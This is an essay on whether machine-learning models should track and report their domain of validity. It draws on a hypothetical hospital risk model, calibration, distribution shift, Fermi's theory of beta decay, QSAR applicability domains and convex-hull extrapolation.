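# Should machine-learning models represent and report the limits of their own validity?

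## What the claim says and the ideas needed to judge it

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from example data instead of rules written by a programmer. Like any model, it gives accurate outputs under some conditions and poor ones under others. The legitimacy thesis is that people are justified in relying on a model only if the model itself tracks the conditions under which it is accurate and reports when they don't hold. Versions of the thesis appear in research agendas, government guidance and writing on AI safety. The thesis applies to models that predict or classify, and also to auditors, which are models or procedures that judge other systems.

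Suppose a hospital builds a model that estimates the chance that a newly admitted patient will die before discharge. The developers train it on the records of patients aged 40 to 80, and it does well for patients in that range. A doctor then enters the data of a 23-year-old. The model returns 4%, in the same format and to the same precision as it would for a 65-year-old. A simple model of this kind multiplies the age by a weight, adds the other terms and converts the sum to a probability, and it can do this for any age. The 4% might be right, but the doctor can't tell from the output that the training data included nobody of this age.

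The example is invented, but Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) ran a similar experiment in *Trust Issues*. They trained several kinds of model to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data, using 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital and 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. They left whole groups of patients (defined by ethnicity, sex, type of admission or diagnosis) out of the training data, then tested whether the models' uncertainty scores identified those patients as unfamiliar. The scores did so only for newborns, who differed from the training patients on more measurements than any other group. In a cruder test, they multiplied one measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and most of the models became more confident as the value became more implausible. The results show that this failure can happen with real clinical data, but these were fairly simple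 networks from 2020, so the results don't establish how common it is now.

### Domain of validity

A model's domain of validity is the set of inputs, conditions and purposes for which its outputs are accurate enough to rely on. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, use the related term "valid operating range", and their notation helps to make the idea exact. Let i be the case, s the system, u the user, and V a variable that equals 1 when the result is good enough and 0 otherwise. The domain of validity at a threshold τ is then

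D(τ) = { (i, s, u) : p(V = 1 | i, s, u) ≥ τ },

the set of situations in which the chance of a good enough result is at least τ. Purpose enters this definition twice, since it settles both what "good enough" means and how high τ should be. An estimate that is off by five percentage points may serve a manager who is planning next week's staffing. It would not serve a doctor who is deciding whether to send the 23-year-old home.

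The same holds for the test scores developers use to judge a model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) holds that a benchmark's limits lie in the inferences people draw from its score, and more ambitious inferences need stronger supporting conditions. A high score on last year's patients is decent evidence that the hospital's model ranks similar patients well, but much weaker evidence that fewer patients will die if doctors follow the model.

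A model's domain of validity may not match the range of its training data, so the hospital's model may also be valid for some patients outside the ages of 40 to 80. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* reports accuracy as AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Models trained only on children did much worse on datasets that included adults, with an AUC as low as 0.547. But a model trained only on patients over 16 predicted well for children.

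Models that read chest X-rays, by contrast, did worse on children. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, trained models on mostly adult X-rays to detect an enlarged heart, then ran them on healthy children under 11. The younger the children, the more false alarms the models raised (a correlation of −0.93 between age and false-positive rate), because a young child's heart takes up more of the chest. A survey of such studies, *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, found consistently worse performance in children, though all the studies used existing records. The hospital's training data includes no one under 40, which is a reason to doubt the model on younger patients, but only tests on them would show where it stops working.

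Average accuracy does not reveal the domain either. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving cars that each complete 62.5% of their journeys. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, while two others fail in ways that no simple rule about road and weather could capture. A passenger in the car that fails in fog can predict the failure by checking the weather before setting off. By the same reasoning, a system that is always wrong is perfectly predictable, so knowing where a model works is different from making it work more often.

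### Documented, represented, reported and acted on

A limit can be documented, represented, reported or acted on, and debates about the thesis tend to confuse these. A limit is documented when it is recorded outside the running system. For example, the hospital's developers may write in the manual that they trained the model on patients aged 40 to 80. A limit is represented when the running system tracks it in an internal state or computation for the case at hand. A line of code that compares the patient's age with 40 and 80 and sets a flag is enough, and so is a score for how far the whole record lies from the training records. A limit is reported when it reaches the user, with the output or in place of it, for instance in a note, placed beside the 4%, that the training data included no patients under 40. A system acts on a limit when it abstains, declining to answer because the expected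 error is too high, or when it defers, passing the case to a person or another system.

In practice, a system can do some of these things without the others. Some hospital tools average the outputs of several models. If the models disagree widely about the 23-year-old but the screen shows only the average, the system represents a limit without reporting it. A banner under every estimate warning that the tool can make mistakes puts a documented limit on the screen, but it is the same for every patient, so it carries no information about this one. A system can also act on a limit without reporting it, for example by leaving patients under 40 off a list of urgent cases.

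Documentation is often incomplete. Erdman and colleagues cite earlier reviews of medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. These reviews found that fewer than one in five devices were approved for use in children, and that 81.6% had no report of the ages of the people studied. A doctor looking for the age range of such a device would often not find it.

Reporting and abstaining are the two ideas people most often confuse. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a program that classifies birds. A user submits a picture of an apple, or a picture of a bird too blurred to identify. The apple is outside the program's domain, while the blurred bird is the right kind of input but has too little detail. In both cases,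 the paper recommends that the program give the reason it can't answer instead of naming a species. In a public comment on the draft, Hyatt asked NIST to loosen this recommendation. He argued that people take calculated risks on imperfect knowledge all the time, so a system should also be allowed to answer when its confidence is low, provided that it attaches a well-calibrated estimate of its uncertainty. The doctor with the 23-year-old might well prefer "between 1% and 30%" to no answer. Which is better depends on the harm a wrong answer would do and the harm of not answering, and a theory of abstention has to weigh the two.

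### The weak and strong forms of the thesis

The weak form of the thesis is that relying on a model is justified only if someone has documented the model's limits. NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, takes roughly this position in saying that organisations should show that a system is valid and reliable, and should document how far its performance generalises beyond the conditions in which it was developed. Its suggested actions go further and include monitoring for operation outside the defined limits, alerting users when this happens and asking a person to review the result. However, staff or separate software could do all of this without any change to the model. NIST is currently updating the framework.

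The strong form of the claim is that the model itself must represent its limits and report them. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) says that AI systems "must be aware of their own limitations" and able to communicate them to programmers and users. The claim does not require awareness, since an age check represents a limit without being aware of anything. Phillips and colleagues propose a similar requirement, called "Knowledge Limits", that a system should identify and declare cases it was not designed or approved for and cases in which its answers are unreliable. They apply it only to systems that are intended or required to be explainable, because they accept that some AI systems need no explanations. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from advanced technology, called Knowledge Limits perhaps the most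 important principle in the draft.

Whether a system satisfies the strong form of the claim can depend on what counts as "the model itself". Zhou and colleagues describe an assessor, a second model that learns from the successes and failures of a first one to predict whether the first will give a valid result in each new case. Suppose the hospital adds an assessor, and it flags the 23-year-old. The combined system now represents and reports the limit, but the model that produced the 4% is unchanged, so on a strict reading the system still fails the strong form. It seems more sensible to count the combined system as the model, since the doctor gets the same warning either way. But this moves part of the problem to the assessor, which has its own domain of validity.

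"Legitimate" here can mean that the doctor has good enough evidence to rely on the 4%, or that the hospital is entitled to use the number to make decisions that affect the patient, such as who gets an intensive-care bed. A patient might dispute that entitlement even when the number is accurate.

### Calibration

The most common measure of whether a model's confidence deserves trust is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. Answers given at 70% should be right 70% of the time. For the hospital's model, which estimates the risk f(X) of a death Y from a patient's record X, calibration means that

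P(Y = 1 | f(X) = q) = q for every value q that the model returns.

Calibration requires that 10% of all patients with an estimate of 10% die. This condition applies to the whole group of patients who receive a given score, not to any one patient's record, so calibration can mislead about individual patients.

Suppose that over a year the model returns 10% for 1,000 patients, and 100 of them die. On these patients the calibration is exact. Now split them by age, supposing that the hospital has used the model outside its intended range:

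| Patients with an estimate of 10% | Number | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 to 80 | 980 | 98 | 90 | 9.2% |
| Under 40 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% |

The estimate is slightly too high for the older patients and five times too low for the younger ones, and the two errors cancel. A doctor who sees only the bottom row has no reason to doubt the figure for a 23-year-old. The developers could check calibration separately for patients under 40, but they would have to think of splitting the data by age, and 20 patients is a small sample.

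A calibrated model can also be useless for every patient. In the Boston data that Ulmer and colleagues used, 13.23% of the stays ended in death. A program that predicted a 13.23% risk of death for every stay would be perfectly calibrated on that data but would not help doctors decide whom to watch.

### Distribution shift and three kinds of uncertainty

Calibration on past patients carries over to future ones only if the future ones are similar. Distribution shift is a difference between the process that generated the training data, p, and the process that generates the cases in use, q. If the hospital opens a trauma unit and younger patients start to arrive, the inputs shift, so p(x) ≠ q(x). Ulmer and colleagues call this covariate shift, though others reserve the term for cases where the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. That relation can also change. If a new treatment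 halves deaths from some infection among 60-year-olds, then p(y | x) ≠ q(y | x) even though the patients look the same, so checking age or any other input would not reveal the change.

An out-of-distribution input is a single case unlike those in the training data, such as the 23-year-old. A shift is a change across a whole population, and it can lower accuracy even when no single patient looks odd. In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*, the AUC of a model that predicts the risk of death from sepsis fell from 0.858 to 0.800 on data from other hospitals. The other models in the study also got worse. A model is still useful for some purposes after a drop of that size, which is another reason to define validity relative to a purpose.

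Being unsure about the 23-year-old can mean three different things. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) sets them out in a way that fits the hospital case well. Fauriat discloses that a language model wrote the essay's prose.

Aleatory uncertainty is variation that the analyst treats as irreducible. For example, two 60-year-old patients may have identical records, yet one dies and the other recovers. A model that sees only those records can do no better than give a probability of death. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatory depends on the analysis, though. If a new blood test would have told the two patients apart, some of what looked like chance was due to missing information.

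Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data or a better model could reduce. The hospital has few records of patients aged 79 or 80, so its estimates for them are unreliable, and more records would improve them. Much of the uncertainty about the 23-year-old is also epistemic. If young patients die of the same things for the same reasons, and the record contains the right measurements, then a few thousand records of younger patients would largely fix the model.

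Frame uncertainty, which Fauriat calls ontological, is uncertainty about whether the model's variables, categories and assumptions suit the problem. The 23-year-old may have a rare inherited heart condition for which the record has no field. The model may also be built to predict the wrong outcome. If the hospital counts a transfer to a hospice as a discharge, the model will rate some dying patients of any age as low risk. More records of the same kind would not help with either problem. The margin of error may not widen either, because the program computes it from the variables it has. Fauriat takes this to be a limit on any reasoning system, which is a much stronger claim and needs its own argument.

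*Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) tries to make the worry about frames testable. Its framework treats the inadequacy of a model's internal representation as a hypothesis, includes a control case in which the representation is adequate, and allows for an inconclusive result. The control matters because a procedure that attributed every error to a faulty frame would not help the hospital distinguish faulty frames from other causes of error.

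## Scientific models that state where they stop applying

The hospital's model estimated a 23-year-old's risk of death at 4%, and nothing in its calculation distinguished that estimate from any other. Some scientific models do better at marking where they stop applying. In physics, a theory's own equations can imply an energy above which the theory must be wrong. In chemistry, developers of toxicity models compute the limits of a model's validity from its training compounds, and regulators expect them to define such limits. Both practices are decades old, so they are a reasonable place to look for evidence of how useful it is for a model to state its limits.

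### An upper bound from inside Fermi's theory

An effective field theory is a theory of particles and forces that physicists trust only up to some energy. Below that energy, the heavier particles it leaves out affect its results through a few constants, which physicists can measure without knowing what those particles are. A classic example is Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron and a neutrino, a very light particle with no charge.

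In Fermi's theory, four particles meet at a single point, and one measured constant, G_F, sets how strongly they interact. *Neutrino Physics* gives its value as 1.16637 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻², where a GeV is roughly the energy contained in the mass of one proton. The unit already hints at trouble. Physicists express the probability of an interaction as a cross-section, the effective target area that one particle presents to another, and in the units of particle physics an area has the dimension 1/energy². The cross-section depends on G_F², which has the dimension 1/energy⁴. To get an area from this, one has to multiply by an energy squared, and when particles collide at energies far above their masses, the only energy left to use is that of the collision itself. The result is

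σ = G_F² s / π,

where √s is the total energy of the collision, in the frame where the two particles have equal and opposite momenta. If the energy doubles, the predicted cross-section quadruples.

It can't keep growing like this, because the probabilities of all the possible outcomes of a collision must add up to 1. Physicists call this requirement unitarity. To apply it, they split the collision into partial waves, one for each value J of the angular momentum, which corresponds roughly to how far off-centre the particles meet. In *Gedanken Worlds without Higgs* (2009), the amplitude of each partial wave is

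a_J = (η e^(2iδ) − 1) / 2i.

Here δ is a shift in the wave's phase, and η, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much of the wave leaves the collision in its original form. The complex number η e^(2iδ) has magnitude at most 1, so its distance from 1 is at most 2. Dividing by 2 gives |a_J| ≤ 1.

Particles that interact only at a point have to meet head-on, so in Fermi's theory the whole effect falls on the wave with J = 0. Take a collision in which a muon neutrino hits an electron and the pair turns into a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) and an electron neutrino. The amplitude is

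a₀ = G_F s / (π√2),

and it reaches 1 when

√s = (π√2 / G_F)^½ ≈ 620 GeV.

Above 620 GeV, the formula violates unitarity. The only measured input to this bound is the Fermi constant, G_F, which physicists can get from decays at very low energy. They could therefore know that the theory would fail by 620 GeV without building a machine that reaches that energy.

The exact cut-off depends on the process, as *Implications Of The Higgs Discovery On Physics Beyond The Standard Model* (2015) warns. It uses the same method to derive 870 GeV for electron neutrinos that scatter off electrons, because its expression for the amplitude is half as large. The formula is also only a first approximation, and higher-order corrections can't be relied on to bring the amplitude back down. The second-order corrections involve integrals that diverge, as *Neutrino Physics* points out, and the theory has no way of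 its own to make them finite.

### The theory fails long before the bound

In fact, Fermi's theory goes wrong at much lower energies. The four particles don't meet at a point. They exchange a heavy particle, the W boson, with a mass of about 80.4 GeV. At low energies the exchange covers such a short distance that it looks like a point, but near 80 GeV the difference becomes large. *Fundamentals of electroweak theory* (2022) shows what happens to the cross-section when the calculation includes the W: it stops rising and levels off, with the W's mass acting as a natural cut-off. For the muon-neutrino collision, the simplest calculation with the W divides Fermi's cross-section by 1 + s/M_W², where M_W is the W's mass. It is then easy to compare how wrong the theory is with how close it is to its own bound:

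| Collision energy | Fermi amplitude as a share of the unitarity bound | Fermi cross-section compared with the calculation that includes the W |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GeV | 0.03% | 1.5% too high |
| 25 GeV | 0.2% | 10% too high |
| 80 GeV | 1.7% | 2 times too high |
| 300 GeV | 24% | 15 times too high |
| 620 GeV | 100% | 60 times too high |

At 80 GeV the theory is wrong by a factor of two, even though its amplitude is under 2% of the value at which an inconsistency would appear. The 620 GeV limit is therefore only an upper bound on the domain of validity, and the theory becomes inaccurate well below it. The domain also depends on how much accuracy is needed. A physicist who needs an answer to within 1% can use the theory up to about 8 GeV, while one who needs only the right order of magnitude could go well past 80 GeV.

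The bound is so loose because G_F combines two unknowns. In the theory with the W, G_F is proportional to g²/M_W², where g is the strength with which the W couples to other particles and M_W is its mass. Low-energy experiments measure this ratio but can't separate its parts. With the measured G_F, the mass is roughly 123 GeV times g, and since g is about 0.65, the W has a mass of 80 GeV. If g had been 0.1, the W would have had a mass of 12 GeV and Fermi's theory would have started to fail there, with the same G_F and the same 620 GeV bound. If g had been close to 5, the theory would have held almost up to the bound. Fermi's equations give no reason to prefer one of these cases over the others.

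A model can also be internally consistent at every energy and still be wrong. According to *Fundamentals of electroweak theory*, when the W boson is included, the amplitude for neutrinos scattering off electrons rises only with the logarithm of the energy, so any conflict with unitarity lies at an astronomically high energy. For antineutrinos there is no logarithm, and this calculation never breaks the unitarity bound. Few physicists would conclude that the theory is correct for antineutrinos at every energy, because staying within the bound is weak evidence that a model works, even though breaking it shows that a model has failed.

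The hospital's model is in a similar position. Its last step converts a sum into a probability, so every output lies between 0 and 1. Without this step, the model would eventually have returned a risk of 130% or −20% for some patient with extreme inputs, and a doctor would have noticed. The conversion makes the outputs more presentable, but it also removes the one kind of error that a doctor could have spotted from the output alone.

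### Whether the theory can be trusted below its limit

The bound shows where Fermi's theory should not be trusted, but some philosophers think that effective theories also give grounds for trusting them within their limits. Scientific realism is the view that successful theories provide knowledge of the world beyond the observations they predict. *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) contrasts a naive realism, which takes the best theories as literally true in every part, with the effective realism that Porter Williams (2019) and James Fraser (2018) defend. An effective realist believes what a theory implies at energies well below its cut-off and suspends judgement on the rest. Such a realist would believe that weak decays at low energy follow one universal constant, but would not believe literally in Fermi's point interaction.

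Williams's case rests on the renormalization group as well as a good track record. The renormalization group is a mathematical procedure that averages out the finest details of a theory and calculates how its constants change as a result. When physicists apply it to many different high-energy theories, they arrive at nearly the same low-energy theory, so the low-energy claims should hold whichever high-energy theory turns out to be right. *Bottoms Up* (2022) reports Williams's view that the parts of a theory that deserve belief are the robust ones, which scientists can detect, measure or derive in several independent ways. On this view, an effective theory contains information about which of its own claims to trust, which is close to what the legitimacy thesis requires of a machine-learning model.

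Laura Ruetsche (2018) doubts that the argument reaches as far as it seems to. According to *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018), she objects that the renormalization group works on a space of possible theories, and whoever sets up that space has already assumed which interactions are possible and how to model them. All of the theories in it are quantum field theories, but the true high-energy theory may not be one. If it isn't, the procedure can't show whether today's low-energy claims would survive it. Ruetsche has put forward a version of effective realism herself, but she questions whether the project can answer a determined sceptic.

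Ruetsche's objection seems right, but it barely affects the claim that Fermi's theory must fail by about 620 GeV, which needs little more than the rule that probabilities add up to 1. It does more to weaken the claim that the theory is safe at low energies whatever happens at higher ones, because that claim requires a survey of all the alternatives, and Ruetsche argues that nobody has done one. Fermi's theory did remain reliable at low energies, because its replacement was another quantum field theory and kept its low-energy results. Physicists now use the same methods on the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, but *Bottoms Up* notes that they are unsure what its successor will look like. If the successor isn't a quantum field theory, they can't appeal to Fermi's case as a precedent.

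Ruetsche is worried about frame uncertainty, in the sense used for the hospital's model. Testing a model against every possible setting of its variables may reveal nothing about a variable it lacks.

Machine-learning models rarely provide even the first kind of limit. Sullivan points out in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that their equations, unlike those of many scientific models, don't refer to processes in the world. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on a set of examples, and the steps inside it need not correspond to any cause. The model therefore contains no physical law that an extreme output could break. Developers do have the training data, though, and chemists have worked out how to use such data to mark where a model applies.

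### The applicability domain in chemistry

A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) is a model that uses a chemical compound's structure to predict what the compound does. For example, it might predict how toxic a compound is to fish from descriptors, which are numbers that summarise properties such as the compound's size or how readily it dissolves in fat. Regulators are interested in these models because they can reduce the need for animal tests. But once a regulator accepts a prediction in place of a test, someone has to decide which compounds the model is suitable for.

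In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose work includes coordinating chemical safety testing, agreed five principles for using QSAR models in regulation. The third is that a model should have a defined domain of applicability. The others require a defined quantity to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, suitable measures of how well the model fits and predicts, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The third principle expresses the weak form of the legitimacy thesis, since developers could satisfy it with a sentence in a report, such as "this model applies to simple alcohols". In practice they usually add a calculation that software can repeat for each new compound, so the limit is represented as well as documented.

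Chemists have several such calculations. Some check whether each descriptor lies within the range of the training compounds, and others measure the distance to those compounds or how densely they are packed nearby. For models fitted by linear regression, a common choice is the leverage,

h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x.

X is a table with one row for each of the n training compounds and p columns, one for each descriptor plus a column of ones for the intercept. The vector x holds the same entries for the new compound, and the prime marks a transpose. The leverage measures how far the new compound lies from the centre of the training compounds, relative to how widely they are spread. The training compounds' leverages always add up to p, so their average is p/n. By convention, chemists set the warning value at three times this average, 3p/n.

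Suppose a model predicts toxicity from an intercept and one descriptor, how readily a compound dissolves in fat. There are 20 training compounds, their mean on the descriptor is 2, and their squared deviations from the mean sum to 20. Since p is 2, the warning value is 3 × 2 / 20 = 0.3. With a single descriptor, the formula simplifies to

h = 1/20 + (x − 2)² / 20.

A compound at 4 has h = 0.05 + 4/20 = 0.25 and passes. A compound at 5 has h = 0.05 + 9/20 = 0.50, so the software flags it. The software flags any compound below about −0.24 or above about 4.24.

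This is roughly what the hospital's model lacked. The check is cheap, and anyone with the training data can verify it.

But passing this test doesn't guarantee that a prediction is reliable. The 20 compounds could consist of ten at 1 and ten at 3, which gives the same mean of 2 and the same sum of squared deviations, 20. The compound at 4 would still pass despite lying outside the range of the training data, although a stricter test based on that range (the convex hull, when there are several descriptors) would reject it. A compound at 2 would have the lowest possible leverage, 0.05, even though the nearest training compounds are a full unit away. Because the data contain only two distinct descriptor values, the developers can't tell whether toxicity rises in a straight line between them or follows a curve.

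The leverage calculation also assumes that the straight line is correct. If it is, the typical error in predicting a new compound is the scatter of the data around the line multiplied by √(1 + h). That is 1.02 times the scatter for the most central compound, at 2, and 1.22 times for the flagged one, at 5. A difference of about 20% would hardly justify a warning on its own. The better reason for caution is that the true relationship may curve beyond the data, and the formula has no term for this.

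A warning may also be unnecessary, because the line may continue as far as 5. An age check would likewise have raised unnecessary warnings about the children in the dengue study.

Other measures can work better than leverage. Tetko and colleagues (2008) compared ways of defining the domain for models of toxicity to a single-celled organism, and found that disagreement among several models' predictions was the most reliable. Disagreement covers more than leverage does because the models can differ in what they have learned about how structure relates to toxicity. But if they all learned from the same compounds, they may all make the same mistake.

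### A compound inside the domain that acts by another mechanism

Suppose the 20 training compounds are simple alcohols and ketones. Such compounds harm fish mainly by dissolving into the fish's cell membranes, so toxicity rises with fat solubility and a straight line fits well. A chemist then enters a compound that has a value of 2 and contains a reactive chemical group. The compound binds to proteins in the fish's gills and kills at a hundredth of the predicted concentration, but its leverage is 0.05, the lowest any compound can have.

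The numbers are invented, but toxicologists know well that reactive compounds, such as some aldehydes, are often far more toxic than their solubility in fat suggests. No choice of warning value would help, because this compound looks as typical as possible on the model's only descriptor. The leverage formula uses the descriptors without the measured toxicities, so it can't detect a change in how structure relates to toxicity.

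Adding a second descriptor that counts reactive groups wouldn't help the developers, because it would be zero for all 20 training compounds. The matrix X′X would then have no inverse, and the regression couldn't estimate a weight for the new descriptor or compute a leverage. A rule that refuses any compound containing a chemical group absent from the training set would work better, and many QSAR developers use rules of this kind. But they can write rules only for features that somebody has thought to list, and deciding which features to list takes knowledge of toxicology that the regression doesn't contain. The OECD's fifth principle, which concerns mechanism, calls for this knowledge, but only "if possible", a qualification that the other four principles don't have.

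Sullivan treats the use of a model on data unlike its training data as an idealization, a simplifying falsehood of the kind scientists routinely accept. On her account, evidence from outside the model has to show whether a particular idealization is harmless. The reactive compound fits this account, because a toxicologist who knows how it acts would reject the prediction at once, while repeating the software's own check would not reveal the error.

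### Useful models and the people who know their limits

The statistician George Box remarked that all models are wrong but some are useful. *All Models Are Wrong, but Useful Models Reveal Their Limits* (Soto, 2026) turns this remark into a claim about what useful models do, and its subtitle offers "constrained understanding" as an antidote to scientific self-deception. The claim is attractive as a description of how scientists ought to choose and use models, but it would be too demanding as a strict test of usefulness. Fermi's theory would have predicted low-energy decays just as accurately if nobody had derived the 620 GeV bound. The bound changed how well physicists could justify relying on the theory and which experiments they had reason to build.

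Who has to know the limit also matters. Michels (2026) objects that an existing account of scientific understanding overlooks how often understanding involves awareness of a model's limitations. That awareness belongs to the scientist. Fermi's equations contain the bound only in the sense that a physicist can derive it from them, and the leverage doesn't help if the chemist ignores the flag. Neither case shows that a model must represent its own limits, as the strong form of the legitimacy thesis requires, although the leverage shows that representing some of them can take little computation.

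Scientists aren't always aware of their models' limits. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists often think they understand a phenomenon or a model better than they do, and that publishing incentives encourage the pretence. They suspect that people are less likely to notice the limits of their understanding when a model looks simple, and give the example of linear regression, the method behind the leverage calculation. A chemist may well look harder for hidden failures in a large neural network than in a line fitted to 20 points.

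One response is to concentrate on finding errors. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* takes this approach from the philosopher Karl Popper and observes that scientists agree much more easily on which explanations are almost certainly wrong than on which is best. The unitarity bound fits this, since physicists could agree that Fermi's theory had to fail long before they agreed on its replacement.

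Smithson (2026), in *Combatting Meta-Ignorance in Science Through Dialogs with Diverse Experts*, is less hopeful about what people can find on their own. He argues that nobody can attribute meta-ignorance, which is not knowing what one doesn't know, to themselves in the present. Other people have to detect it, and colleagues with the same training and opinions probably won't. This claim is about human psychology and is separate from the general theorems on what a system can know about itself. It may be too strong, since a person can suspect a gap without being able to say what is in it. But it fits the case of the reactive compound, because a second chemist with the same 20 compounds and the same formula would have passed it too.

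## Arguments that a model must report its limits, and the objections

A physicist can derive where Fermi's theory breaks down, and a chemist can check the leverage reported with a prediction. The doctor who reads 4% for a 23-year-old has no similar check, because the hospital's model returns only the number. The arguments for requiring a warning start from the doctor's reliance on the number, the patient's right to an explanation, and the way scientists test claims.

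### Reliance on an unqualified output

The argument from reliance has four premises:

1. People take an output without a qualification to hold for the case they asked about.
2. They often can't see when it doesn't hold.
3. The system or its developers can find out more cheaply than they can.
4. Whoever can prevent a foreseeable mistake most cheaply should prevent it.

If these premises are true, the developers should make the system report when its output may not be valid. The fourth premise is familiar from accident law, where the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

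Doctors seem to take models' outputs at face value. Trafton's *How to create “humble” AI* mentions earlier findings that intensive-care doctors defer to systems they think reliable even when their own intuition disagrees. The philosopher Timothy Williamson's account of assertion, on which people should assert only what they know, suggests why this could be reasonable. If a man tells a friend before the draw that her lottery ticket will lose, he is almost certainly right, but she can fairly complain that he didn't know. If speakers mostly follow Williamson's rule, a listener can treat a flat statement as a sign that the speaker is in a position to know.

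A hospital that puts 4% on a doctor's screen comes close to asserting it, although the program itself doesn't assert anything in Williamson's sense. Nobody at the hospital knows that the patient's risk is 4%. Some philosophers think an assertion needs only good grounds, not knowledge, but the 4% probably doesn't meet even this standard, since the training data included nobody under 40. Still, Williamson's rule counts only against the unqualified number. The hospital could comply by adding a warning or by showing nothing, just as the man could have told his friend the odds.

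The claim that users can't see the problem is most plausible when the problem is an unusual combination of features. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, imagine training data on patients aged 25 to 60 in which all the Hispanic patients are between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient is within the age range in the manual, so a doctor who checks the manual has no reason to worry. With dozens of measurements per patient, there may be many such gaps.

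Developers can detect some of a model's limits more easily than doctors can, but not all of them. Only the developers hold the training records, so they can compare a new patient with those records with far less effort than a doctor can. But a doctor who knows that the 23-year-old has an inherited heart condition can see that the estimate ignores it, while the developers may never find out. The argument therefore supports a duty to report the limits that software can easily detect, and leaves the doctor to watch for the rest.

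The costs of a wrong output often fall on someone other than the user. Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Humble Machines*, are concerned with the people whom a system judges, such as applicants for loans. Suppose that a default costs a lender nine times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. Lending to an applicant who will repay with probability p then makes sense for the lender only if

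p ≥ 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

The lender refuses all applicants with an 85% chance of repaying, although 85 in every 100 of them would have repaid. It won't discover this from its own records, because the people it refuses never get a loan to repay.

Knowles and colleagues want developers to weigh the two costs more evenly and to have the system refer applicants near the threshold to a person, which works only if the system's confidence is well calibrated. This approach is now called "Humble AI". In *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025), Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues applied it to software that ranks job applicants, where people with unusual backgrounds tend to rank low. Their version displays the uncertainty in each ranking. They have held preliminary discussions with recruiters but left for later studies whether the extra mental effort of considering this uncertainty makes people trust the results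 more. Trafton describes a similar design for medical diagnosis, from a project led by MIT researchers. If the system's confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, it requests particular tests or recommends a specialist.

Referring cases near the threshold to a person doesn't protect everyone, however. An applicant unlike anyone in the training data may get an estimate of 0.3, far below the threshold of 0.9, and the system will refuse the loan without involving a person.

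### The rights of the person affected

Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?*, start from an applicant of this kind, an immigrant who is younger and better educated than any immigrant in the lender's training data. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People affected by an automated decision have a right to a reasonable explanation of it.
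2. A reasonable explanation includes whether the model extrapolated, which means going beyond its training data.
3. So they have a right to know whether it extrapolated, and in what respects.

Cao and Yousefzadeh (2022) want regulators to require models to report their limits with every decision. In *Clueless AI*, they propose a clause to this effect for Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which was then a draft.

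By extrapolation they mean that a new case lies outside the convex hull of the training data. If the training cases are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the hull consists of all their weighted averages,

h = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, where every αᵢ ≥ 0 and the αᵢ add up to 1.

The extent of the extrapolation for a new case x is the distance from x to the nearest point h in the hull.

Suppose a model uses only age and blood pressure, and its training data contain a 40-year-old with a pressure of 120, an 80-year-old with 120 and an 80-year-old with 180. On a graph, the hull is the triangle formed by these three points. A 45-year-old with a pressure of 170 would pass a separate check on each variable. But at age 45 the triangle reaches only up to 127.5, so this patient is well outside it. The nearest point in the triangle is a 65-year-old with a pressure of 157. The system could therefore report that the patient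 is too young, and has too high a pressure, for its training data.

Yousefzadeh and Cao ran this calculation on three well-known datasets. In the Adult income data, which researchers use to predict earnings from census records, 52% of the 16,281 test cases lay outside the hull of the training data. For 7%, nobody in the training data had the same gender, race, country of origin, marital status and class of work. One was a 55-year-old woman from Thailand with a master's degree and a managerial job. When Yousefzadeh and Cao let the type of job vary, the nearest point in the hull was a 26-year-old Thai woman in clerical work. In credit data from FICO, 54% of test cases lay outside the hull. In a dataset of over a million health records of US veterans with HIV, about 15% of the test records did.

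The FICO figure is doubtful. FICO uses negative numbers such as −7 and −8 as codes for missing information, but the calculation seems to treat them as quantities. For example, it changes one applicant's "net fraction installment burden" from −8 to 12, although a debt burden of −8 has no meaning.

The distances also need careful interpretation, because they combine raw differences in age, blood counts and other variables as if they shared a unit. One veteran, whom Yousefzadeh and Cao call Bob, lies 189 from the hull. His platelet count, which is normal, accounts for 42% of the squared distance, while his creatinine, which is ten times that of the nearest point in the hull, accounts for less than 1%. Changing the units would change these shares. A doctor would learn more from individual comparisons, such as the rate at which Bob's kidneys filter blood, which is 5, compared with 88 for the nearest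 point. Any rate under 60 suggests kidney disease.

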